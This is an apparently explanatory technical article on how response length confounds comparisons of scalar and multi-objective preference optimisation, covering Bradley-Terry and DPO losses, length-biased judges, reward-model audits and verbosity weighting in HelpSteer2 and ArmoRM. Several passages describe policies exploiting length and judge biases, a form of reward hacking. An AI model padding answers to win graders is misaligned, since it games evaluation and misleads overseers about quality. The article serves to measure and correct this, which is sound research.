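# Response length as a confound when comparing scalar and multi-objective preference optimisation

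## The two kinds of preference signal and the two places where length enters

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers tune a language model on judgments about which answers are better. It usually follows pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In scalar preference optimisation, each answer gets one overall score, or each pair of answers gets one label for the better of the two. In multi-objective preference optimisation, annotators score several attributes of an answer separately, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the developer combines the scores with weights or trades them off during training.

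Researchers mostly test whether the second form yields better models by training one model on each signal and having another language model, the judge, compare their answers. Training on preferences often makes answers longer, by an amount that depends on the signal, and judges often favour longer answers. A model can therefore win the comparison because its training made its answers longer.

### From judgments to a reward

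Scalar training usually starts from preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The developer fits a reward model to many such pairs. This is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

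$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset $D$:

$$L_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 for a pair ranked correctly with a reward gap of 1, and 1.31 for a pair ranked incorrectly with the same gap. The label doesn't record why an answer was preferred. If the chosen answer is longer in more than half of a dataset's pairs, a reward that rises with length lowers the loss, and nothing in the formula distinguishes it from a reward that tracks quality.

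Multi-objective training starts from ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, released 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model then returns a list of numbers $R(x,y)$, one per attribute, and training minimises the squared distance to the annotators' scores $a$:

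$$L_{reg} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,a)\sim D}\,\lVert R(x,y) - a \rVert_2^2$$

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two losses in this way and train both on one shared network. Adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley–Terry reward leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a reward of 2 on another. Regression scores have a fixed scale, so they can be compared across prompts.

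Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on binary labels may learn to reward length as if it were quality, while one that must predict verbosity as a separate attribute can distinguish the two. They offer this as an explanation for their model's high accuracy but did not test it directly. Later results from the same group give some reason for caution, because splitting the signal into attributes did not by itself improve accuracy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added better/worse labels to the HelpSteer2 answer pairs to compare regression and Bradley-Terry losses on matched data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, regression on all five attributes reached 92.4% and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7%. Regression on helpfulness alone, which is a scalar signal even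 though it uses the regression loss, reached 93.0%.

The reward then has to shape the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model, now called the policy $\pi$, generates answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point $\pi_{ref}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The best policy under this penalised objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels.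 What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is in effect Bradley-Terry training with the policy in place of the reward model. It uses the same labels, so any length imbalance between chosen and rejected answers affects the policy directly.

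### One prompt, scored both ways

The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* include an example prompt that asks for a description of photosynthesis, the effect of light intensity on it, and the ways plants have adapted. One answer takes about 250 words, with numbered stages and bullet points. The other covers most of the same material in about 120. Both are correct, but the guidelines rate the longer one "slightly better" because its style and formatting are preferable and it adds some facts. In the table below, the preference label comes from those guidelines, while the attribute scores are invented for illustration.

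| | Long answer (about 250 words) | Short answer (about 120 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar label | chosen | rejected |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 7.60 | 6.95 |

The last row combines the attributes into one number using the aggregation weights from *HelpSteer2*: 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, and zero for complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench prompts. With these weights, the sum agrees with the scalar label. Changing the verbosity weight to −0.4 lowers the long answer's score to 6.40 and the short one's to 6.55, so the short answer wins even though every rating stays the same. The weights therefore need close scrutiny when the attributes include verbosity.

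PPO can use the weighted sum directly. For DPO, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, computed the sum for each, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring as the chosen and rejected answers. A multi-objective signal has therefore often become a scalar by the time the policy trains, and the two arms of the comparison differ only in how that scalar was produced. Some methods keep the attributes separate throughout. SteerLM, also from NVIDIA, trains the model to produce answers with requested attribute values, so the user can ask for a verbosity of 2 and a correctness of 4.

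The two kinds of signal mostly agree. In the matched data, preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in rated helpfulness. But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so something other than rated helpfulness influenced their choices. Length is an obvious possible explanation, but a less likely one here because the guidelines told annotators to penalise needless verbosity and to choose the shorter answer when all else was equal. Preference data gathered without such rules has less protection against the influence of length.

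### The judge and the win rate

Once the models exist, somebody has to grade them. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so most comparisons rely on an automatic benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, has a fixed set of 805 instructions meant to represent what users typed into a public demo. The tested model $m$ and a fixed baseline $b$, a GPT-4 Turbo model from late 2023, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and returns a probability $f$ that the tested model's answer is the better one. The raw win rate is the average:

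$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers to instruction $x$. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of $w$ into $100 - w$.

Arena-Hard-Auto (usually called Arena-Hard) takes the same approach with harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 user queries down to 500 demanding prompts, many of them technical. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline (GPT-4-0314 in the original set-up) on a five-point scale. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

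Randomising or swapping the order of the responses does not correct for length. AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected deliberately, because the human annotators in its data had a similar bias. That choice became harder to defend once the benchmark became a public leaderboard and developers had a reason to exploit the bias. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length by varying how much detail they asked the same model to give. The GPT-4 Turbo baseline's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

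That is a range of 41 points with no change to the model's weights. Some of it reflects real differences in quality, since a terse answer may leave out something the user needed. But published differences between training methods are often a few points, and a much smaller shift in verbosity could produce them.

### Why a mediator still confounds the conclusion

The causal story so far has this shape:

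training signal → response length → judge's verdict

In causal inference terms, length is strictly a mediator here. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives the usual definitions, in which a confounder is associated with both the exposure and the outcome but lies off the causal pathway between them, while a mediator lies on it. Answer length is a consequence of the experimenter's choice of signal for each arm, so it cannot have influenced that choice. Dubois and colleagues accordingly model length as an "undesirable mediator", though they also call it a confounder in looser passages, as much of the field does.

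The looser term, "confounder", fits the question of whether one signal produces better answers. The difference in raw win rate between two arms is a valid measure of the signal's total effect on the verdict. But people want to draw a conclusion about quality, which they can't observe directly, so they use the verdict as a stand-in. The signal affects both quality and length, and both affect the verdict. Length is therefore a confounder in the ordinary sense when we infer from "the judge preferred these answers" that "these answers are better", because it varies with quality across the arms and separately affects the verdict.

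One remedy is to estimate what epidemiologists call the controlled direct effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines it as the effect of the exposure after eliminating any variation in the mediator. The length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval 2 is meant to estimate this effect, using a regression that predicts the verdict for answers of equal length. If the signal and length interact, for instance because the judge rewards extra length in only one arm's answers, the direct effect varies with length, and subtracting it from the total effect no longer isolates the part due to length.

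Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more facts, as the long photosynthesis answer did. Strictly, length bias is only the part of a preference that depends on length when quality is held fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adopts a similar standard for reward models, requiring only that length not affect the reward when the answer's correctness stays the same.

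### How the two entry points reinforce each other

Length enters a comparison through the training signal, which sets how long each arm's answers become, and through the judge, whose sensitivity to length affects the win rate. The distortion is roughly the difference in length between the arms multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to length. There is therefore little or no distortion when the arms' answers are equally long, even if the judge is biased, or when the judge is insensitive to length, even if the arms' lengths differ greatly.

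In practice neither factor is reliably zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the evidence: longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, models grow wordier under both RLHF and DPO, and judges show a verbosity bias of their own. The most instructive experiment is an older one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (open-ended questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogue). They then threw the learned reward away and replaced it with one that knew nothing but length:

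$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only reward is highest when an answer has a target length $L$, set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. Simulated judges preferred models trained with this reward to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For models trained with learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

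On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Length-only training evidently changed the answers in other ways that the judges liked. Still, the length-only reward contained no information about quality and matched the learned rewards, so a win rate of this size is not enough to conclude that a reward model has learned what a good answer is.

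The link is stronger when a language-model judge also supplies the training signal, by labelling preference pairs or scoring answers during training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that policies may then learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving their answers. If a similar judge grades the final comparison, it will reward the habits that training reinforced. Checkpoint selection can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Both HelpSteer2 papers used MT-Bench, another benchmark with a language-model judge, to choose which saved version of each model to report, and a judge biased towards length will tend to select the wordier version.

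Length can bias the comparison in either direction. *One Bias After Another* finds that an older reward model, based on DeBERTa, favours verbose answers, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrect and penalise them. A multi-objective signal with a negative weight on verbosity can likewise make answers shorter. If the judge favours length, the model trained on that signal gets a lower raw win rate even if its answers are just as good, so the comparison understates what the signal achieved.

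## Measuring how much verbosity a scalar reward has absorbed

A scalar reward can absorb an unintended preference for length, and the strength of that preference varies across datasets and models. Anyone running a comparison has to measure it in the labels, in the fitted reward and in the trained model's answers, because an effect that is strong in one can be weak in the next.

### How one score takes up length

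*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured how often annotators preferred the longer answer in MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. Of the 30,847 judgments left after dropping ties, 58.7% compared answers of clearly different length, meaning that one had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Annotators chose the longer answer in 73% of those judgments.

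A reward needs very little to exploit this. Suppose it starts at zero for every answer, so that every pair has a predicted probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693. Now add one parameter, $\theta$, to the score of the longer answer in each of these pairs. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sigma(\theta) - 0.73$$

At $\theta = 0$ the slope is −0.23, so gradient descent raises $\theta$. It stops when $\sigma(\theta) = 0.73$, which happens at

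$$\theta = \log\frac{0.73}{0.27} = 0.99$$

Ferrara and colleagues report this log-odds figure. The loss on these pairs has fallen to 0.583, even though the reward has used no information about the answers' content.

On pairs of clearly different length, this length-only reward agrees with the annotators 73% of the time. It can't rank the remaining 41.3% of judgments, where its accuracy is no better than 50%, so its accuracy over the whole dataset is about 63.5%. A reward model with 65% accuracy on MultiPref would therefore beat a word count by less than two points, even though it would appear to have learned something about quality.

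The 0.99 hardly depends on the cut-off. Ferrara and colleagues repeated the calculation with ratios of 1.25, 2 and 3 and got 0.91, 1.04 and 1.05. Subtracting these overlapping groups from one another gives approximate figures for separate bands:

| Length of the longer answer, relative to the shorter | Share of judgments | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 14% | 65% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 19% | 71% |
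| 2 to 3 times | 19% | 74% |
| More than 3 times | 21% | 74% |

The annotators' preference for longer answers levels off once one answer is about twice as long as the other. A reward that kept rising with length would therefore overstate that preference, and by more as the policy's answers got longer.

Many features predict labels, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that combining many criteria into one score favours traits that are easy to measure, such as verbosity, and that a policy can produce these more easily than better reasoning. Their argument is conceptual, but the timing of changes during training gives it some support. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked a DPO run on dialogue data. Within the first tenth of an epoch, answers became almost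 twice as long as the starting model's, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked. Further training only made the answers longer and moved the policy further from its starting point. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to exploit length early and never learned the harder features.

The loss doesn't correct the mistake later, because it has no way of detecting one. Write the difference between two answers' scores as a difference in quality plus a bonus for length:

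$$\big[q(y_1) - q(y_2)\big] + \theta\,\big[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting any number $c$ from $\theta$ and adding it to $q$ for every long answer leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for their model, which also allows each annotator a separate bias. The labels would look the same whether MultiPref's longer answers were better or the annotators simply liked length. More judgments from the same annotators wouldn't distinguish these two explanations, but Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set from people known to be unbiased could.

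The 0.99 therefore measures the whole preference associated with length. The length bias with quality held fixed could be smaller, or larger if the longer answers were on average worse. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a separate length parameter alongside the policy, it settled between 0.61 and 0.81 depending on the model. This range is a useful indication, but the training procedure, rather than the labels, determined how much of the preference was attributed to length.

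### From labels to longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues then trained three models with ordinary DPO on the MultiPref judgments. They had already fine-tuned each model on the answers that most annotators chose, so the increases below come from the preference stage alone.

| Model | Before DPO (tokens) | After DPO (tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 288.6 | 384.5 | 96 (33%) |
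| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 309.7 | 378.2 | 68 (22%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 312.7 | 394.8 | 82 (26%) |

They also capped answers at 512 tokens, so the true increases may be larger.

A moderate preference for long answers in the labels can become a strong one in the policy. Under the penalised objective that DPO and PPO share, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so an extra reward of $c$ for long answers multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by $e^{c/\beta}$. The MultiPref annotators favoured longer answers by 2.7 to 1, which gives $c = \ln 2.7 \approx 0.99$. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Ferrara and colleagues used, a fully optimised policy would shift the odds by a factor of about 20,000. With a $\beta$ of 0.5 the factor would be 7. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but Park and colleagues did get longer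 answers from runs with smaller values of $\beta$, as the formula predicts.

Length is an awkward test of this mechanism because some of the extra length may be useful. Ferrara and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with an attribute that can't affect quality. They added signatures to the answers in another dataset and simulated 60 annotators, who on average favoured women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds, nearly as strong as the preference for length in MultiPref. DPO raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96. In log-odds, this increase is about a third of what the formula predicts at the optimum.

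The strength of the preference in the labels does not determine how far the policy will move, however. MultiPref's annotators favoured answers with Markdown formatting by 0.98 in log-odds, about as strongly as they favoured longer ones. DPO raised the smaller model's rate of Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that far fewer judgments (26.4%) compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one. An auditor who looked only at the labels would have expected similar shifts in length and formatting.

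Held-out judgments show how much of the learned reward was length. For a DPO model, the test is whether its implicit reward (the scaled log-ratio in the DPO loss) ranks the annotators' choice higher. In an earlier set of runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it did so for 64.0% of pairs with clearly different lengths and 52.1% of pairs with similar lengths. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored about 73% on the first group, and on the second the reward was barely better than chance. This small model had mostly learned to predict length. The gap between the two groups was 11.9 points for this model and 9.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the problem was somewhat milder in the larger model but still present.

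### Why DPO answers outgrow their training data

Early work on this problem, including Singhal and colleagues' test of a length-only reward, covered RLHF with a separate reward model and did not address DPO. A DPO policy trains on a fixed set of answers, with no reward model scoring new ones, so it was unclear whether it could exploit a reward in the same way.

Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two human preference datasets, one of dialogue (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data) and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summary data. The trained models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

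To find out why, Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on answer length. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward on answers in the training data, but 30% to 46% on answers that the trained policies wrote themselves. They concluded that the implicit reward extrapolates badly, with hardly any length bias on answers like those it was fitted to but a large one on answers unlike them.

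There is probably a second, more mechanical contribution. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{\text{len}(y)} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each extra token adds a term to the sum, and because the terms can be positive or negative, the sum doesn't favour long answers in general. But when the policy wrote the answer, the expected value of each term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the reward tends to rise with length even if the labels contained no preference for it. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average term was 0.033. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, another 100 tokens would add about 0.33 to the reward, a third of the 0.99 that the labels attach to a clearly longer answer. This effect probably accounts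 for some of Park and colleagues' 30% to 46%.

SamPO, a variant of DPO, tests fairly directly whether the number of terms also causes the lengthening. It samples tokens from the longer answer so that both answers in a pair contribute the same number of terms. If unequal token counts were the main cause, SamPO should shorten the answers. In Ferrara and colleagues' runs it lengthened them, from 385 tokens to 421 on the smaller model and from 378 to 383 on Llama. Adding a length parameter to absorb the annotators' preference removed about half of the extra tokens on all three models. These results come from a single dataset, but they suggest that the labels matter more than the token count. The remaining extra tokens could reflect content that needed the space, preferences among pairs below the 1.5 cut-off, or poor extrapolation of the kind Park and colleagues describe.

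### Auditing a scalar reward

The audit compares the reward model with a baseline that always predicts that the longer answer wins. It tests both on preference pairs that the reward model did not train on, and records accuracy separately for pairs of similar and of clearly different length, because overall accuracy would hide differences between the two groups. The reward model should beat the baseline where the lengths differ and beat 50% where they are similar. A large gap in its accuracy between the two groups is a warning sign of length bias but not proof, since annotators may find pairs of very different length easier to judge.

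A second reward model is a poor judge for this measurement. When Ferrara and colleagues used one to grade their 8-billion-parameter policies, its scores closely tracked length, rising from 4.9 for the shortest answers to 6.7 for the longest. They relied instead on the gap in held-out accuracy because it doesn't involve a judge.

Next come the correlations. Sample perhaps eight answers to each of several hundred prompts, score them all, and compute the correlation of reward with length twice. The pooled version treats all the answers as one sample. The within-prompt version computes a correlation for each prompt and averages over the set of prompts $X$:

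$$\rho_{within} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \text{corr}_{y}\big(r(x,y),\ \text{len}(y)\big)$$

The correlation between length and reward can have opposite signs when pooled across prompts and when measured within each prompt. Suppose three answers to a simple factual question have 10, 20 and 30 tokens and rewards of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, while three answers to an essay question have 300, 400 and 500 tokens and rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The correlation over all six answers is −0.93, which looks like a strong preference for brevity, but the correlation within each prompt is +1.

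For training, only the within-prompt figure matters, because the policy improves only by shifting probability between answers to the same prompt. Studies often report pooled figures, such as Park and colleagues' 30% to 46%, which aren't interchangeable with within-prompt ones. Reporting the slope, as reward per 100 tokens, also helps, because reward can correlate almost perfectly with length yet differ only trivially between short and long answers.

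For DPO models, a further precaution is to use answers written by a third model. Summing over tokens pushes the correlation between reward and length up if the policy wrote the answers and down if the reference model did. Answers from a third model have neither bias built in.

Even the within-prompt correlation mixes length with quality, since the longer of two answers may contain more information. The remaining step is to compare a short correct answer with a long incorrect one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this, with 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer (for safety prompts, an appropriate and an inappropriate one), and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct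 one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

Pairing every correct style with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy those in which the wrong answer has it. Three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested show how far apart these can be:

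| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the highest average but scored below chance when style favoured the wrong answer. SOLAR showed the opposite style bias. The last column is often more informative than hard accuracy alone, because hard accuracy also falls when a model is bad at spotting errors.

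An audit for length should use only the grid cell that compares concise correct answers with detailed, plain-text wrong ones, because the other two hard pairings also involve Markdown. The difference in length varies by subject. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406, but in code the averages are 503 and 623. Skywork's hard accuracy on code was only 30.7%, and verbosity probably doesn't explain all of that low score, given how little the lengths differ. These scores date from October 2024, and some later reward models penalise length instead, so an audit should test the reward actually in use.

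Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models with better hard scores lead to policies that depend less on style. They used four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset of 60,000 examples, and the four policies that PPO had produced from them. They compared each policy's Arena-Hard result with and without a statistical correction for length and Markdown. Policies lost less from the correction when their reward model had higher hard accuracy on chat. This is encouraging, but with only four policies, even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance once in 24 tries. The result also does not separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

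If the audit finds a large length effect, a developer can reduce it with ODIN (which separates length from the rest of the reward), a length penalty or post-hoc calibration, but each of these methods also alters the arm being compared.

### What output length can establish

Comparing how long the trained models' answers are does not replace the audit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with either a scalar reward model or a generative one, which is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then scores both. Answers averaged 1,872 in length with the scalar reward and 1,292 with the generative one (they give no unit). About 62% of the gap was padding in which the model explained or praised its own work, which averaged 417 with the scalar reward and 58 with the generative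 one.

But the two runs differed in more than the type of reward model. The scalar run used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for its group. The generative run used a new algorithm, BRPO, that compares each answer with one picked at random from the group and records only a win or a loss. The scalar reward model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs from many domains, and the generative one on about 10,000 writing pairs. Jia and colleagues had selected those writing pairs for quality using a scalar reward model, so any length preference in that model could have carried over to the generative one. Some of the scalar run's answers also degenerated into gibberish early in training, and it isn't clear how much that affected the average length.

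The experiment also does not compare a scalar signal with a multi-objective one. The generative model's critique covers several writing principles, but the policy receives only one overall verdict for each answer.

Its scalar reward model was more accurate than its generative one but produced a wordier policy. On two in-house tests of writing preferences, the scalar model agreed with the labels 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, against 57.5% and 54.8% for the generative model. An audit therefore can't treat a high score on preference pairs as assurance that the policy's answers will stay short.

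## Finding the length term inside a multi-objective reward

Splitting a reward into attributes does not remove a preference for length, because any of the attributes can carry one. Suppose each attribute score is the sum of a quality part, a length part and noise:

$$a_i(x,y) = q_i(x,y) + b_i\,\ell(y) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the response length and $b_i$ is the number of points that attribute $i$ gains per unit of length at fixed quality. Multiplying by the aggregation weights $w_i$ and adding gives

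$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i q_i + \Big(\sum_i w_i b_i\Big)\,\ell(y) + \sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i$$

The expression in brackets is the reward's length slope. It is zero only if none of the weighted attributes responds to length or if negative terms cancel positive ones. Developers have arranged this by giving verbosity a negative weight, subtracting verbosity from the other attributes, or making length a separate objective. Otherwise, the reward keeps whatever length slope was in the ratings.

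### A verbosity attribute with a negative weight

Annotators for HelpSteer2 are instructed to rate verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings. One example prompt in the guidelines asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while an eight-word sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. The average verbosity rating across the whole dataset is also 2, for answers that average 1,493 characters. A negative weight on this attribute therefore penalises saying more than the prompt needed, even when the extra detail is useful, because under the guidelines an answer counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from insight.

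Wang and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict verbosity separately can distinguish verbosity from quality. The regression loss does not guarantee this, because a flexible enough model minimises the loss by predicting the average score annotators would give on each attribute. If annotators rated longer answers as more helpful, the helpfulness prediction will rise with length whether or not the model also predicts verbosity. Joint training might still improve the features the attributes share, but the more dependable benefit is that the developer gets a verbosity score, which must then be subtracted by giving it a negative weight in the combined reward.

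Helpfulness ratings tracked length less closely in HelpSteer2 than in the original HelpSteer, leaving less of a length effect to subtract. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.06 with rated verbosity and 0.08 with length in characters, compared with 0.26 and 0.20 in HelpSteer. Given these correlations and the published standard deviations, helpfulness rose by about 0.10 points per 1,000 characters in HelpSteer2 and 0.45 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues take the lower correlations as a sign that length and complexity influenced annotators less. They may be right, but HelpSteer2's answers were also three times as long on average, and an extra sentence probably adds less to an answer that is already long. The correlations also pool answers from all prompts, so they could hide a stronger relationship among answers to the same prompt.

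The paper gives two sets of weights for its 70-billion-parameter reward model. The set used for the RewardBench results gives verbosity a weight of −0.4, while the set used to train the policies omits verbosity and complexity. The table below applies both sets to the same hypothetical slopes, in points per 100 tokens.

| Attribute | Slope (invented) | RewardBench weight | Contribution | Training weight | Contribution |
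|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| Correctness | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.45 | −0.009 | 0.45 | −0.009 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| **Length slope** | | | **−0.060** | | **0.096** |

With these slopes, the same reward model penalises length on the benchmark and rewards it in training, so the policies were not trained against verbosity, despite the −0.4 weight. The 340-billion-parameter model also has a negative verbosity weight for RewardBench, −0.33. (Its helpfulness weight appears as "0, 3", presumably a misprint for 0.3.) The weights came from a search for the best RewardBench accuracy, so the negative signs are weak evidence of what annotators wanted.

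Answer lengths still barely changed. On MT-Bench, answers averaged 1,514 characters before preference training, 1,497 after PPO and 1,492 after iterative DPO, both of which used the score without a verbosity term. An ordinary DPO run, which used only the helpfulness ratings to label pairs, averaged 1,532. Its signal was scalar and came from the same annotations, yet answers grew by only 1%. The ratings therefore seem to explain the stable lengths better than the reward's multi-objective form does. Gentle training could also have contributed, since PPO ran for only 64 steps.

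In SteerLM, the length term is in the attribute values that the user requests. Wang and colleagues requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 for complexity and verbosity, because requesting 4 for all five gave worse answers. The original HelpSteer work had used 4 for all five. Anyone comparing SteerLM with another method needs these values as well as the reward weights.

### Subtracting verbosity from the other attributes

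*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that predicts 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets. A small gating network sets the aggregation weights based on the prompt, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so verbosity can't be penalised with a negative weight, as it is in HelpSteer2. Because most of the attributes correlate strongly with verbosity, any such weighting would carry the verbosity bias into the final score.

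ArmoRM therefore corrects each attribute before the gate combines them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \ \text{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}}(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings instead of raw values. The reference dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is UltraFeedback. An invented example with five answers shows the effect.

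| Answer | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| E | 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

For $n$ answers without ties, Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Before the correction, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they add up to 20 and the correlation is 0. The best answer changes from E to B. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.47 and 0.60 gives the same ranking, because rankings change only when two scores cross. The Pearson correlation is zero at a single value of $\lambda$, 0.49, which is the slope of a regression of helpfulness on verbosity.

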